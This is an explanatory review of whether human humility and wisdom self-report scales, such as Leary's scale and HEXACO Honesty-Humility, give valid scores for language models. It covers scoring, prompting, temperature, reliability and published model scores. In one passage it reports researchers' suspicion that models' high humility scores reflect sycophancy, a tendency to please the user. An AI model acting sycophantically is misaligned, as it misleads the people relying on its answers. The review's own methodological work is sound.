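# Are Human Humility and Wisdom Questionnaires Valid for Language Models?

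## What humility and wisdom questionnaires ask, and what makes a score valid

A self-report scale is a questionnaire on which the respondent rates self-descriptive statements, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Psychologists use these scales to measure traits they cannot observe directly, such as extraversion, anxiety, humility or wisdom, which they call constructs. Researchers have recently started giving the same questionnaires to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and reporting the scores much as they would for people. A high score on a humility scale could then lead readers to conclude that the model is humble.

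Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and ratings of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant with a characteristic manner. Either stage can affect its questionnaire answers, since the documents may include the questionnaire and the ratings may have favoured modest-sounding replies.

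Few studies have given humility or wisdom scales to language models. Most of what researchers know about how models answer questionnaires comes from general personality inventories, especially those for the Big Five (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). Applying those findings to humility or wisdom scales requires justification.

### The instruments

Krumrei-Mancuso (2025), in *Intellectual Humility*, defines intellectual humility as awareness of one's intellectual limitations and appropriate attention to them. Several research groups began measuring it at about the same time in the 2010s, so more than a dozen measures now exist. Self-report is by far the most common kind. Nearly all definitions include awareness that one may be wrong, but researchers disagree about which other qualities belong to the trait, such as love of learning or the ability not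 to feel threatened by one's limits.

Statements for this trait are hard to write because a person who claims to be humble probably isn't, as *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* (Alfano, Iurino and colleagues, 2017) points out. Humility scales therefore tend to avoid the word and describe how a person holds opinions. The *Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale* (Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse, 2016) has 22 statements in four subscales. "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them" belongs to the subscale on respect for others' viewpoints. "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" belongs to the subscale on overconfidence, and agreeing with it lowers the score. The other two subscales cover openness to revising one's views and "independence of intellect and ego", which means not feeling attacked or small when someone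 disagrees.

The General Intellectual Humility Scale, which Leary, Diebels and colleagues (2017) present in *Intellectual Humility*, has six items, including "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong". None of the items concerns feeling attacked. The two questionnaires use the same name for what they measure but differ in how much they cover, which matters when comparing a model's scores on them.

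Honesty-Humility is a different trait from intellectual humility. It is one of six in the HEXACO personality inventory, and Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes high scorers as people who avoid manipulating others for gain, feel little temptation to break rules, care little for luxury and claim no special status. Its four facets are sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. The short version in *The HEXACO–60* (Ashton and Lee, 2009) measures the trait with ten items, such as "Having a lot of money is not especially important to me" and the reverse-scored "I want people to know that I am an important person of high status". None of the ten is about being wrong. The HEXACO item closest to intellectual humility, about being flexible in one's opinions when people disagree, counts towards Agreeableness. According to a review of the field from the John Templeton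 Foundation (2018), findings about general humility do not automatically apply to intellectual humility, or the reverse. A model's Honesty-Humility score is therefore weak evidence about whether it recognises the limits of what it knows.

Wisdom scales ask more about a person's life than humility scales do. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) compares several of them. Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale has 39 items on a cognitive, a reflective and an affective dimension. One reflective item is "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". The cognitive items all describe the opposite of wisdom, as in "You can classify almost all people as either honest or crooked". Glück and colleagues explain this as a way to reduce social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. Jeffrey Webster's Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale has 40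 items on openness, emotional regulation, humour, reminiscence and critical life experience, with statements such as "I have overcome many painful events in my life". One of its openness items, quoted in *Wisdom and wellbeing in polish older adults*, is about sampling "a wide variety of different ethnic foods".

The San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE) comes in several lengths. *Can seven questions determine how wise you are?* (Lafee, 2021) describes a seven-item form, cut down from 28 items, with one statement for each component of wisdom: self-reflection, prosocial behaviour, emotional regulation, acceptance of diverse perspectives, decisiveness, social advising and spirituality. One statement is "I remain calm under pressure". In the 24-item form, used in *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)*, agreeing with "I have trouble making decisions" lowers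 the score. A respondent who hesitates because the evidence is weak may therefore lose points for a habit that looks rather like intellectual humility.

All three wisdom scales are about the respondent in general. To assess wise reasoning, meaning recognising the limits of one's knowledge, weighing other perspectives, expecting change and seeking compromise, a researcher has to look at how the respondent handles a concrete problem.

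### From ratings to a score

To score a questionnaire, the researcher first reverses the ratings for statements where agreement indicates less of the trait, then adds or averages all the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, each reverse-scored rating is subtracted from 6, so 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays the same. Here are four statements from the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale with invented ratings.

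| Statement | Rating | Reversed? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them. | 5 | no | 5 |
| I welcome different ways of thinking about important topics. | 4 | no | 4 |
| My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas. | 2 | yes | 4 |
| When someone contradicts my most important beliefs, it feels like a personal attack. | 1 | yes | 5 |

The total is 18 out of 20, an average of 4.5. Someone who forgot to reverse the reverse-scored items would get 12, an average of 3.0, and would describe a very humble respondent as moderately humble.

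Reversed items also guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, and Alfano and colleagues balanced their item pool for that reason. How well this works depends on the scale. A respondent that answers 5 to every item would score a perfect 5.0 on the six-item scale of Leary and colleagues, which has no reversed items, and would look extremely humble. On the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale, which reverses 11 of its 22 items, the same respondent would score 66 out of 110, the scale's midpoint, and look neutral. On the short Honesty-Humility scale, which reverses six of its ten items, it would average 2.6 and look slightly arrogant.

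Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's scale is balanced overall but not within its subscales. It reverse-scores every item in two subscales and no item in the other two, so a respondent that always agrees gets the highest scores for openness and respect and the lowest scores on the reversed subscales. A respondent that denies having feelings will disagree that it feels small or attacked. Reverse scoring then gives it full points for independence of intellect and ego, though it may have meant only that it feels nothing.

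A scoring key also depends on how the answers are numbered. In the form of Ardelt's scale that *Exploring the Wisdom Structure* describes, 1 stands for "strongly agree" and 5 for "strongly disagree". The key therefore reverses the eight wise-sounding statements, since the other 31 already give a high number to people who reject them. A researcher who uses the published key but numbers the answers from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", as on a standard response scale, will get Ardelt's scores backwards. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored models' answers with each instrument's own key, including reverse scoring, and then put the results on a common range.

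### How a model takes the test

A language model receives a questionnaire as a prompt, the text it must continue, rather than on paper or a web form. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. The set included HEXACO but no scale for intellectual humility or wisdom. Their neutral prompt told the model that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire and had to respond with a single integer, then gave the questionnaire's original instructions, the response scale and one item. A program read the number from each reply and treated unusable replies as missing, about 7 percent of the neutral requests. Two other versions of the prompt asked the model to answer either as a typical human or as itself, using "functional analogs" of human experience.

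The wording of the prompt is therefore part of the test. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, note that when researchers also describe a character for the model to play, the prompt is both the measuring instrument and, together with the model's weights, the respondent. In an ordinary survey, the respondent exists before the questionnaire is written. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) used a fixed instruction prompt that included a rule for how an AI should apply statements written for humans to itself. Such a rule makes answers easier to obtain, but it also partly determines what they mean.

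The number that comes back also depends on chance. A model computes a score for every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or digit) and turns the scores into probabilities. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) restricts this step to the five digits of the response scale. If s₁ to s₅ are the model's scores for the digits 1 to 5, the probability of answer i is

p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / [exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(s₅ / T)]

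where T is the sampling temperature, a setting that the researcher chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top answer and a high one spreads it out; at zero, software simply takes the digit with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 2. At temperature zero the answer is always 4. At temperature 1 the model gives a 4 about 62 percent of the time and a 5 about 23 percent, and its average answer is 3.99. At temperature 2 the average falls to 3.64, since the lower digits now get a larger share. Temperature therefore changes the expected score as well as the scatter around it, and two studies with different settings may disagree about a model without any difference in the model.

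Studies handle sampling randomness differently. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) set the temperature to zero and averaged five runs. Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, kept the default temperature and ran everything three times to see whether the models' opinions would stay consistent. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to word ratings, not personality ratings, recommends temperature zero when repeated runs aren't feasible and otherwise suggests averaging over several. Schwager and colleagues use the probabilities of the possible answers instead of sampling, which distinguishes a highly probable 4 from one that is only slightly more likely than the other answers. Averaging reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct an error that the prompt introduces into every run.

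Whether the items share a conversation also matters. Plisiecki and colleagues sent each item in a separate request, so no answer could influence another. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) instead picks a first question at random, assigns it a random answer, and has the model predict each later answer from all the earlier questions and answers. This is closer to how a person fills in a questionnaire, remembering earlier answers. But language models are very good at continuing patterns, so the answers may agree because the model is continuing a transcript that began with a random answer.

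### Correlation, reliability and validity

Most of the evidence about questionnaires consists of correlations. A correlation, r, describes how closely two sets of numbers from the same respondents rise and fall together:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two numbers for respondent i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is +1 when the pairs of numbers lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. If every respondent gives the same answer to an item, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. This hardly ever happens with hundreds of people, but Plisiecki and colleagues had to drop 32 items because the models they could use for those questionnaires had answered them identically.

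Reliability is the consistency of scores, whatever they measure. The usual index of consistency among items is Cronbach's alpha. For items with equal spread it depends on only two things, the number of items k and their average correlation with one another, r̄:

α = k · r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) · r̄]

Ashton and Lee report an average correlation of .27 among the ten Honesty-Humility items in their student sample. The formula gives 2.7 / 3.43, or .79, which is the alpha they report. Twenty items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .88. A long scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its items correlate only weakly with each other. A scale without reversed items will also have a high alpha if respondents differ mainly in how readily they agree with statements, rather than in the trait being measured.

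The other main kind of reliability is stability over time, meaning that people keep their rank when they retake a questionnaire. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), the six-item humility scale had alphas, which measure agreement between items, of .86 to .90 in people. A control group's scores before and after an unrelated conversation correlated at .90.

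Neither index carries over directly to a model. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time because of the setting, and would do so even if it had no traits. Alpha requires respondents who differ, so a researcher must decide what counts as a respondent. Suppose a researcher treats a hundred runs of one model as a hundred respondents and sends each item in a fresh conversation. The answers are then independent draws with an expected correlation of zero, so alpha will be near zero however steady the model's general tendency. If each run instead presents all the items in one conversation, alpha may rise sharply. Alpha makes more sense across different models, though the sample is then small. In a comparison of decisions, Wodziński and colleagues counted three runs of each of seven models as 21 cases, even though three runs of one model are not equivalent to three people.

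A score is valid if it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. Alfano and colleagues follow a three-phase scheme for building a valid questionnaire. They first review what experts mean by the construct and write items to cover it. They then collect answers and examine the factor structure, the pattern of which items rise and fall together. Finally, they check that scores correlate with measures of related traits, correlate much less with measures of unrelated ones, and agree with a criterion, an outside measure such as rated behaviour. These steps establish what a score means in the population that supplied the data, which so far has been human.

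### From an item to the claim that a model is humble

Wodziński and colleagues gave seven models and 35 Polish physicians and psychologists a nine-item scale of intellectual humility about a specific domain, then summed the ratings. The models averaged 41.43 out of 45 and the experts 29.03. Concluding from these averages that the models are humbler than the experts requires several inferences.

The score must be stable. If rewording the instructions or replacing digits with letters would have produced 33, then 41.43 reflects one prompt more than the models. Stability is easy to test, and a score that fails the test can't support any further conclusions.

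A total score may be stable even if the items measure unrelated things. For the score to measure one trait, the items must correlate in models in the same pattern that led psychologists to infer a single trait in people. Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the scale relates to its trait in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, a twelve-point gap between them has no clear unit.

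The answers may also form a consistent pattern for reasons other than the trait being measured. The model may choose whatever looks good, agree with most statements, or have been trained on the questionnaire and its scoring key (researchers call this contamination). Wodziński and colleagues suspect that human self-report scales, when given to models, measure sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, and the effects of safety training that teaches a modest tone. These would explain the score of 41.43 about as well as humility would.

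The claim that a model is humble begins to matter to its users when it concerns how the model behaves. A model that accepts that its beliefs may be wrong should change a wrong answer when shown good evidence, and keep a correct answer when the evidence against it is bad. A questionnaire score that predicts this behaviour is useful even if the trait structure found in humans is missing. In that case, the score supports only a narrower claim about predicting certain behaviour, and leaves open whether "humble" is the right word for that behaviour.

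A valid score also requires that the concept being measured apply to the respondent. Webster's item about painful events presupposes that the respondent has lived through such events, so a model's 6 is hard to read as a report of that experience, even if the score is stable and predictive. Leary's item "my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" presupposes less, since a system can store and revise claims without having a life history. But it still presupposes that the respondent has beliefs of its own and that "I" refers to whatever produced the score.

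## How well these questionnaires work in people

A person who fills in a humility scale clearly has beliefs, and "I" clearly refers to that person. Human answers therefore show how well the questionnaires work under the conditions they were designed for. If a scale measures humility poorly in people, there is little reason to expect it to do better in language models. Psychologists have tested the humility and wisdom scales themselves on people, so this baseline doesn't depend on findings about general personality inventories.

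### The self-report paradox

Self-report is difficult because claiming to be humble is immodest and because people who lack humility may not know it. Westbrook (2022), in *The Validity of the General Intellectual Humility Scale*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, considers the lack of awareness more serious because it distorts the answers of people who are trying to be honest. Someone who dismisses inconvenient evidence as false remembers spotting a falsehood rather than dismissing evidence.

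Suppose Anna and Ben each met good evidence against their views ten times last year. Anna changed her mind six times and remembers the four times she should have but didn't. Ben changed his mind twice and dismissed the other eight pieces of evidence as nonsense, so he remembers meeting good evidence only twice and changing his mind both times. When they rate themselves out of 5 on whether they reconsider their opinions in light of evidence, Anna gives herself a 3 and Ben gives himself a 5. Neither is lying or trying to impress anyone, but Ben scores higher even though he changed his mind less often in response to good evidence.

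Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, call this the "humility paradox". They also doubt that anyone can recall every encounter with conflicting evidence, judge their conduct in each, and average the results, as rating a general statement requires. People probably give the answer that sounds appropriate instead. Glück and colleagues expect a similar problem with wisdom, since wise people are unlikely to call themselves wise and may score lower than others.

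The indirect wording of the items seems to limit boasting fairly well. Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026), in *Intellectual Humility: Validation and Comparison of Four Self-Report Scales*, report that scores on Leary's six-item scale correlated only .03 with social desirability in its original validation. In their own sample of 698 Germans, scores on both Leary's scale and the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale correlated .23 with a tendency to exaggerate one's good qualities, which is modest but higher than they had expected.

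Reversed items have a weakness too, because a person may reject a statement such as "Things often go wrong for me by no fault of my own" either out of self-knowledge or because they think nothing ever goes wrong for them. Ardelt, who used many reversed items in her wisdom scale, found no relation between its scores and social desirability. But a later study that Glück and colleagues cite found correlations of .20 with self-deception and .24 with impression management.

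Rewording the items can't give Ben the memories he lacks. The items also describe habits that almost any reasonable person would like to have, such as listening to opponents and following the evidence. Westbrook therefore suspects that a high score mainly shows that the respondent values intellectual humility. A respondent that had only learned which attitudes people admire would also score high.

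### Tests of the six-item scale

Leary's team ran three experiments, which Westbrook describes in detail, to test whether scores on their scale predict how people treat arguments. In one, participants read an essay that was favourable to religion, hostile to it, or balanced. High scorers were less certain of their own religious views and thought better of the essays' writers. They also rated the hostile and balanced essays, but not the favourable one, as more accurate than low scorers did. In another, participants judged a politician who had changed his mind on an environmental issue after learning more about it. Republicans with high scores judged him more kindly than Republicans with low scores, but the score made no difference among Democrats and Independents. The last experiment compared strong and weak arguments for flossing. High scorers were better at telling them apart than low scorers,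 but only among participants who didn't floss.

Leary's team had predicted effects in the whole sample but found them only in parts of it. For the essays, they explained that only 23 percent of participants disagreed with the favourable one, against 56 percent for the hostile one, so there was less disagreement for humility to soften. That is plausible, but Westbrook suggests instead that the scale measures respect for evidence and reason, which would show up most clearly in groups where such respect is less of a norm. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

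Other research is more favourable to the scales. Krumrei-Mancuso lists studies in which people with higher scores had more general knowledge, less often claimed to know things they didn't, and judged their own knowledge more accurately. Knöchelmann and colleagues cite links between higher scores and both information-seeking and openness to opposing political views. Ellwood's *People with greater intellectual humility show greater scrutiny toward "fake news"* (2021) describes a series of studies in which high scorers looked more critically at misinformation about the coronavirus.

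Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that people who scored higher on humility were better at telling true headlines from false ones and had better insight into their own accuracy. They did not lean towards one answer overall, as they would if they were simply cautious and called most headlines false. This is probably the best evidence that the scales capture more than good intentions. It seems to conflict with a 2023 paper by Costello and colleagues, whose title states that intellectual humility questionnaires "fail to predict metacognitive skill". Krumrei-Mancuso, who co-wrote one of the scales, cites that paper as a reason to ask what the questionnaires measure.

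Westbrook designed a set of tests so that people could not pass them just by valuing humility. The tests are derived from the definition behind Leary's scale, under which humble people attend to the evidence for their beliefs and to their own limits in judging it. The sample was 481 Americans from an online panel, with quotas to bring the shares of conservatives, moderates and liberals close to national figures.

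Participants first rated 50 claims that lack adequate support, such as that routine vaccines cause autism, from "totally sure it's false" to "totally sure it's true". They then marked which of the claims they believed they had carefully researched. Another questionnaire measured the bias blind spot, the belief that biases affect other people more than oneself. Participants read descriptions of common biases and rated how prone they and the average person were to each. The score is the gap between the two ratings. Earlier research had found that people who claim to be less biased than average are not, so a large gap indicates that someone is unaware of their limits. The last test was about global warming, where political loyalty makes the evidence hard for some people to accept.

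| If the scale is valid, high scorers should… | Result |
|---|---|
| believe unsupported claims less on average | r = −.13, as predicted but weak |
| endorse fewer such claims | −.09, not significant |
| be certain of fewer such claims | −.08, not significant |
| endorse fewer claims that they say they researched | .01, no relation |
| have a smaller bias blind spot | r = +.17, the wrong direction |
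| show less influence of politics on belief in global warming | no such effect |
| believe in global warming more, at the same political orientation | yes |

The most damaging result is for the bias blind spot, the test closest to what "humble" means. People who described themselves as aware of their fallibility were slightly more likely to think themselves less biased than others, even after Westbrook controlled for scientific knowledge and reasoning. High scorers also rejected more of the unsupported claims as certainly false (a correlation of .15). That may reflect sound knowledge, but on its own it isn't evidence for or against humility.

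All of these correlations are small, and they come from one online sample. A correlation of .17 means that the two scores share about 3 percent of their variance, and the favourable correlation of −.13 accounts for even less. Correlations this small can be informative about averages over hundreds of people, but they are almost no help in judging a single respondent, which is what calling a particular model humble requires.

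Teaching can also raise scores. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable*, a trial with 400 participants, Mahjabin and Baten had a language model explain intellectual humility to people and ask them to apply it to their own situations. Their scores on Leary's seven-point scale rose by 0.19 points more than those of a control group, and the difference remained two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten conclude that humility itself increased. But the conversation taught awareness of one's limits, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise one's own, and the questionnaire items cover the same topics, so participants may have become humbler or may just have come to think more highly of humility.

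### What other people notice

Ratings by acquaintances help avoid the paradox, since acquaintances can see faults that the respondent can't. When Alfano's team compared self-ratings with ratings by people who knew the respondent, the correlations on the four subscales ranged from .28 to .47, according to Knöchelmann and colleagues. The two kinds of rating therefore share 8 to 22 percent of their variance, so self-reports seem to reflect some of what other people can see. Acquaintances' ratings are also imperfect, because acquaintances see a person only in certain settings and may have adopted that person's account of themselves.

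The results are less encouraging when questionnaire scores are compared with recorded behaviour. In a 2023 study by Hanel and colleagues, linguists coded conversations for signs of intellectual humility, such as interrupting less and presenting opinions as tentative. These signs were unrelated to scores on the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale. Knöchelmann and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour may not match their thoughts. That explanation would be easier to accept for Leary's scale, which asks only about thoughts. The comprehensive scale also covers respect for others' viewpoints, which one would expect to hear in a conversation. In its original validation, the total score followed that subscale almost perfectly (a loading of .99, against .37 for lack of overconfidence).

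The choice of scale also changes the conclusion. In the German sample, scores on the comprehensive scale and on Leary's correlated .47, somewhat below the .61 to .71 of earlier work. The comprehensive scale correlated .32 with Honesty-Humility and Leary's correlated .11, which confirms that intellectual humility and Honesty-Humility are different traits in people. With related traits controlled for, people who scored high on the comprehensive scale were slightly more hostile to opposing political parties relative to their own, the opposite of what Knöchelmann and colleagues had predicted.

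Part of the difficulty may be that a total score combines different things. PsyPost's *Two forms of intellectual humility have opposite links to mental health* describes research in which the form concerning one's own fallibility and the form concerning other people were linked to mental health in opposite ways. Two respondents with the same total could therefore differ in the part that matters for a given prediction.

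### Rating oneself and reasoning aloud

Wisdom researchers have an alternative to self-report that is decades old. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, the respondent thinks aloud about an invented person's problem and trained raters judge the answer. Glück and colleagues used a problem about people who look back on their lives and realise that they haven't achieved what they wanted. What could such a person consider and do? Raters scored the transcripts from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

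- factual knowledge about human life and development
- procedural knowledge, meaning strategies for dealing with problems
- life-span contextualism, or attention to a person's age and circumstances
- value relativism, or acceptance that people have different priorities
- recognition and management of uncertainty.

A respondent doesn't have to claim any virtue to do well, and usually doesn't know that the test is about wisdom. Glück and Baltes had earlier found that telling people to give a wise answer made some of them do worse. But the raters are a source of error. Two students rated each criterion, and their agreement ranged from .47 for contextualism to .72 for procedural knowledge. It was .53 for uncertainty, the criterion closest to intellectual humility. The total over all ten ratings was more reliable, with an alpha of .85.

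Glück and colleagues gave this task and three self-report scales to people in Austria. The scales were Webster's, Ardelt's and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory, which treats wisdom as inner peace and a sense of self that doesn't depend on outside things. They found these correlations:

| | Webster's scale | Ardelt's scale | Self-Transcendence Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt's scale | .26 | | |
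| Self-Transcendence Inventory | .50 | .58 | |
| Berlin paradigm | .23 | .25 | .30 |

Self-report doesn't explain the low correlations in the bottom row, because Webster's and Ardelt's self-report questionnaires agree with each other hardly better than either does with the Berlin task. Unreliability doesn't explain the weak agreement between the two questionnaires either. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what it would be if both were perfectly reliable. For Webster's and Ardelt's scales, with alphas of .90 and .86, this gives .26 / √(.90 × .86), or about .30. The two questionnaires measure largely different things under the name of wisdom, so anyone who reports that a respondent "scored high on wisdom" has to say which questionnaire they used.

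The researchers also used two outside criteria. For one, they asked the public, through newspapers and radio, to nominate people they considered wise, and 47 nominees took part. The nominees scored higher than control participants on all four measures. The difference on the Berlin task became only marginally significant after controls for education and vocabulary, while the differences on the questionnaires barely changed. Nomination is a rough criterion because some nominators knew their nominee much better than others did.

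The other criterion was how wisely people talked about their own lives. Participants described a very difficult experience and a serious conflict, and a separate panel rated the wisdom of each account. Scores on Webster's scale correlated .26 with the ratings of the difficult experience, and scores on Ardelt's scale correlated .26 with the ratings of the conflict. For the Berlin task, the correlations were .20 with the difficult experience and .22 with the conflict. Rated performance on an invented problem therefore predicted how wisely people discussed their own troubles no better than the questionnaires did. Ardelt has argued that an intelligent person can give a very wise answer about a fictitious life and act much less wisely in their own. This objection is relevant when researchers give such problems to language models, which are very good at producing balanced advice.

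### Humility in a particular disagreement

Both the humility scales and the Berlin paradigm give each person a single score, as if humility or wisdom stayed the same across situations. Krumrei-Mancuso instead describes the trait as the distribution of a person's humility over many situations, and notes that humility can vary more within one person across situations than it does between people. For example, someone may gladly take advice about cooking but none about politics.

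One response is to ask about a specific topic, as the Specific Intellectual Humility Scale does with items such as "My views about [topic] may change with additional evidence or information". Westbrook points out that a high score may then mean that someone is humble about the topic or that they never cared about it. On eight of twelve topics, people with higher scores were less likely to say that their view came from their own research.

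Another response is to ask about a real event. In the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which Brienza and colleagues published in 2018, respondents recall a situation they experienced and report how they reasoned in it. The subscales cover the four elements of wise reasoning, from recognising one's limits to seeking compromise, and add a fifth, taking an outsider's view. Researchers can thus score wise reasoning in people either by having raters read or hear the reasoning or by asking the reasoners themselves about a concrete case.

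Rudnev and colleagues built their humility measure on the same principle. Each participant recalled three recent differences of opinion: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. After describing when and where each one happened, they answered six questions about what they had done, such as whether they had listened carefully to the other person. They first answered yes or no, and those who said yes were asked how much. The researchers tested the method on two online samples in the United States (357 and 236 people, after removing many bot-like responses) and on 2,567 adults in rural Honduras, many with little schooling.

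In all three samples, people reported more humility in disagreements where they had been wrong than in those where they had been right. Differences between people made up 26 percent of the variance in the English-speaking sample, 19 percent in the Spanish-speaking one and 44 percent in the Honduran one. The remaining 56 to 81 percent was variation within the same person. The paper's headline figure for this variation, 74 to 81 percent, holds only for the two American samples. Hondurans also reported more humility towards a parent or a boss than towards someone below them in status. This accounted for a gap between men and women, since women more often recalled disagreements with their children.

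In the English-speaking sample, scores averaged over the three events correlated .28 with Leary's scale and −.01 with social desirability. Within a single event, the new measure correlated .53 with the part of Brienza's scale about considering other viewpoints, but only .32 with the part about recognizing one's limits. It therefore seems better at measuring how people treat an opponent than how they judge their own knowledge. The results also depend on a statistical correction for the tendency to say yes to everything. Without this correction, Hondurans appeared equally humble whether they had been right or wrong.

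The method still relies on self-report, as Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge, and it only partly avoids the paradox. If Ben is asked about a disagreement in which he was wrong, he has only two to choose from, and he behaved well in both. But a question about a disagreement in which he was sure he was right may well remind him that he hardly listened.

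## What language models score, and how wording changes the score

Only one study, by Wodziński and colleagues (August 2026), appears to have published intellectual humility scores for language models. Seven models averaged 41.43, and 35 Polish clinicians averaged 29.03 on the same scale. Researchers who combine humility scales with AI usually test people. For example, *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) had human participants rate statements from the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale. Honesty-Humility scores for models are easier to find, though mostly for outdated models. Nobody seems to have published a model's score on a wisdom scale.

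### Seven models and 35 clinicians

Wodziński and colleagues studied disability assessment in Poland, where local boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care from someone else. Families' benefits depend on the decision. The researchers gave 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models fictional descriptions of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, and asked them to rate how well each person functioned and to say whether the person needed such care. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6-27B.

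The respondents separately filled in the topic-based Specific Intellectual Humility Scale, rating its nine statements from 1 to 5, so totals run from 9 to 45. The models averaged 4.60 per statement and the clinicians 3.23, slightly above the midpoint. The models' totals also varied much less, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of 1.99, against 8.05 for the clinicians.

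It is less clear how the models took the humility scale. The article counts 462 requests to the models, but the 20 cases and two open questions, each given three times to seven models, account for all of them ((20 + 2) × 3 × 7 = 462). That leaves no requests for the nine humility statements, so the count doesn't show whether a model saw them together or one at a time, or whether its total score comes from one run or several. The article puts the prompts in its supplementary materials.

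The models scored far higher than the clinicians. Wodziński and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U, which counts the model–clinician pairs in which the model scored higher, with ties counting as half. Seven models and 35 clinicians make 245 pairs, and U was 241, so a model outscored a clinician in about 98 percent of pairs. The published effect size, .62, confirms that each model entered the comparison once. If the groups didn't differ, U would average 122.5, with a standard deviation of √(7 × 35 × 43 / 12), or 29.6. The observed U is 4.0 standard deviations above that average, and dividing 4.0 by the square root of 42, the number of respondents, gives .62. If three runs of each model had counted as 21 respondents, there would have been 735 pairs, and a U of 241 would have given an effect size of only about .29.

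A high score on this scale isn't always good. Wodziński and colleagues warn that someone who treats every belief as equally important may be unable to decide anything. The clinicians averaged 13 years of experience, so if the statements concerned their own field, many may have had good reasons for firm views. That would fit Westbrook's finding, on the same type of scale, that people with higher scores were less likely to have researched the topic themselves.

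The researchers also asked whether humility went with better judgment. Neither the clinicians nor the models showed a significant relationship between rating people's functioning as lower and granting care more often, although one would expect it. Humility scores were unrelated to either judgment. Wodziński and colleagues conclude that the models' humble self-descriptions didn't make their decisions more coherent.

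For the clinicians this is weak evidence, because a sample of 35 can reliably reveal only a fairly strong correlation. For the models it is hardly evidence at all. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about .79 to be statistically significant, and the models' scores were so alike that even a real relationship would look weak. Suppose that humility and consistency correlate at r = .50 in a group as varied as the clinicians. The models' scores vary only about a quarter as much, so u, the ratio of the two standard deviations, is 1.99 / 8.05, or .25. If everything else that affects consistency stays the same, the correlation among the models would be

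r′ = r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²) = .14

Detecting a correlation that small with reasonable confidence would take nearly 400 models. In the study, seven models with nearly identical scores showed no visible pattern, which isn't enough evidence to determine whether a humbler model decides more consistently.

The open questions show more about how the models reasoned. Polish rules tie the need for care to a person's "basic life needs", and the researchers asked what that phrase means. Most psychologists included emotional and social needs. Most models, like most physicians, listed survival and self-care, such as eating, washing and getting dressed. Only two models mentioned psychological or social needs, and only in connection with safety or with expressing basic needs. The models had rated themselves as very willing to reconsider their views, yet most of them gave a narrow reading of a contested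 term. But nobody offered them the psychologists' reading and asked them to reconsider, so their willingness to revise went untested.

### Honesty-Humility, from GPT-3 to Llama 3

Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 the 100-item HEXACO inventory, which includes 16 Honesty-Humility items, with instructions much like those a person would read on paper. They wanted five complete sets of answers at each of three temperatures and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. They got one set at temperature 0, five at 0.5 and two at 1.0. The Honesty-Humility averages were 4.69, 4.30 and 4.50 out of 5, respectively, whereas people typically average between 3 and 3.5 on HEXACO traits.

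GPT-4 refused to answer some questions, saying that an AI has no feelings to report. The high averages therefore cover only the eight runs in which it answered as if it had them, and nobody knows what it would have scored in the other runs. Barua and colleagues expected a system trained to predict human writing to score about as humans do, so the result surprised them. They suspected that OpenAI's adjustments after that training had raised the score, but they could not check.

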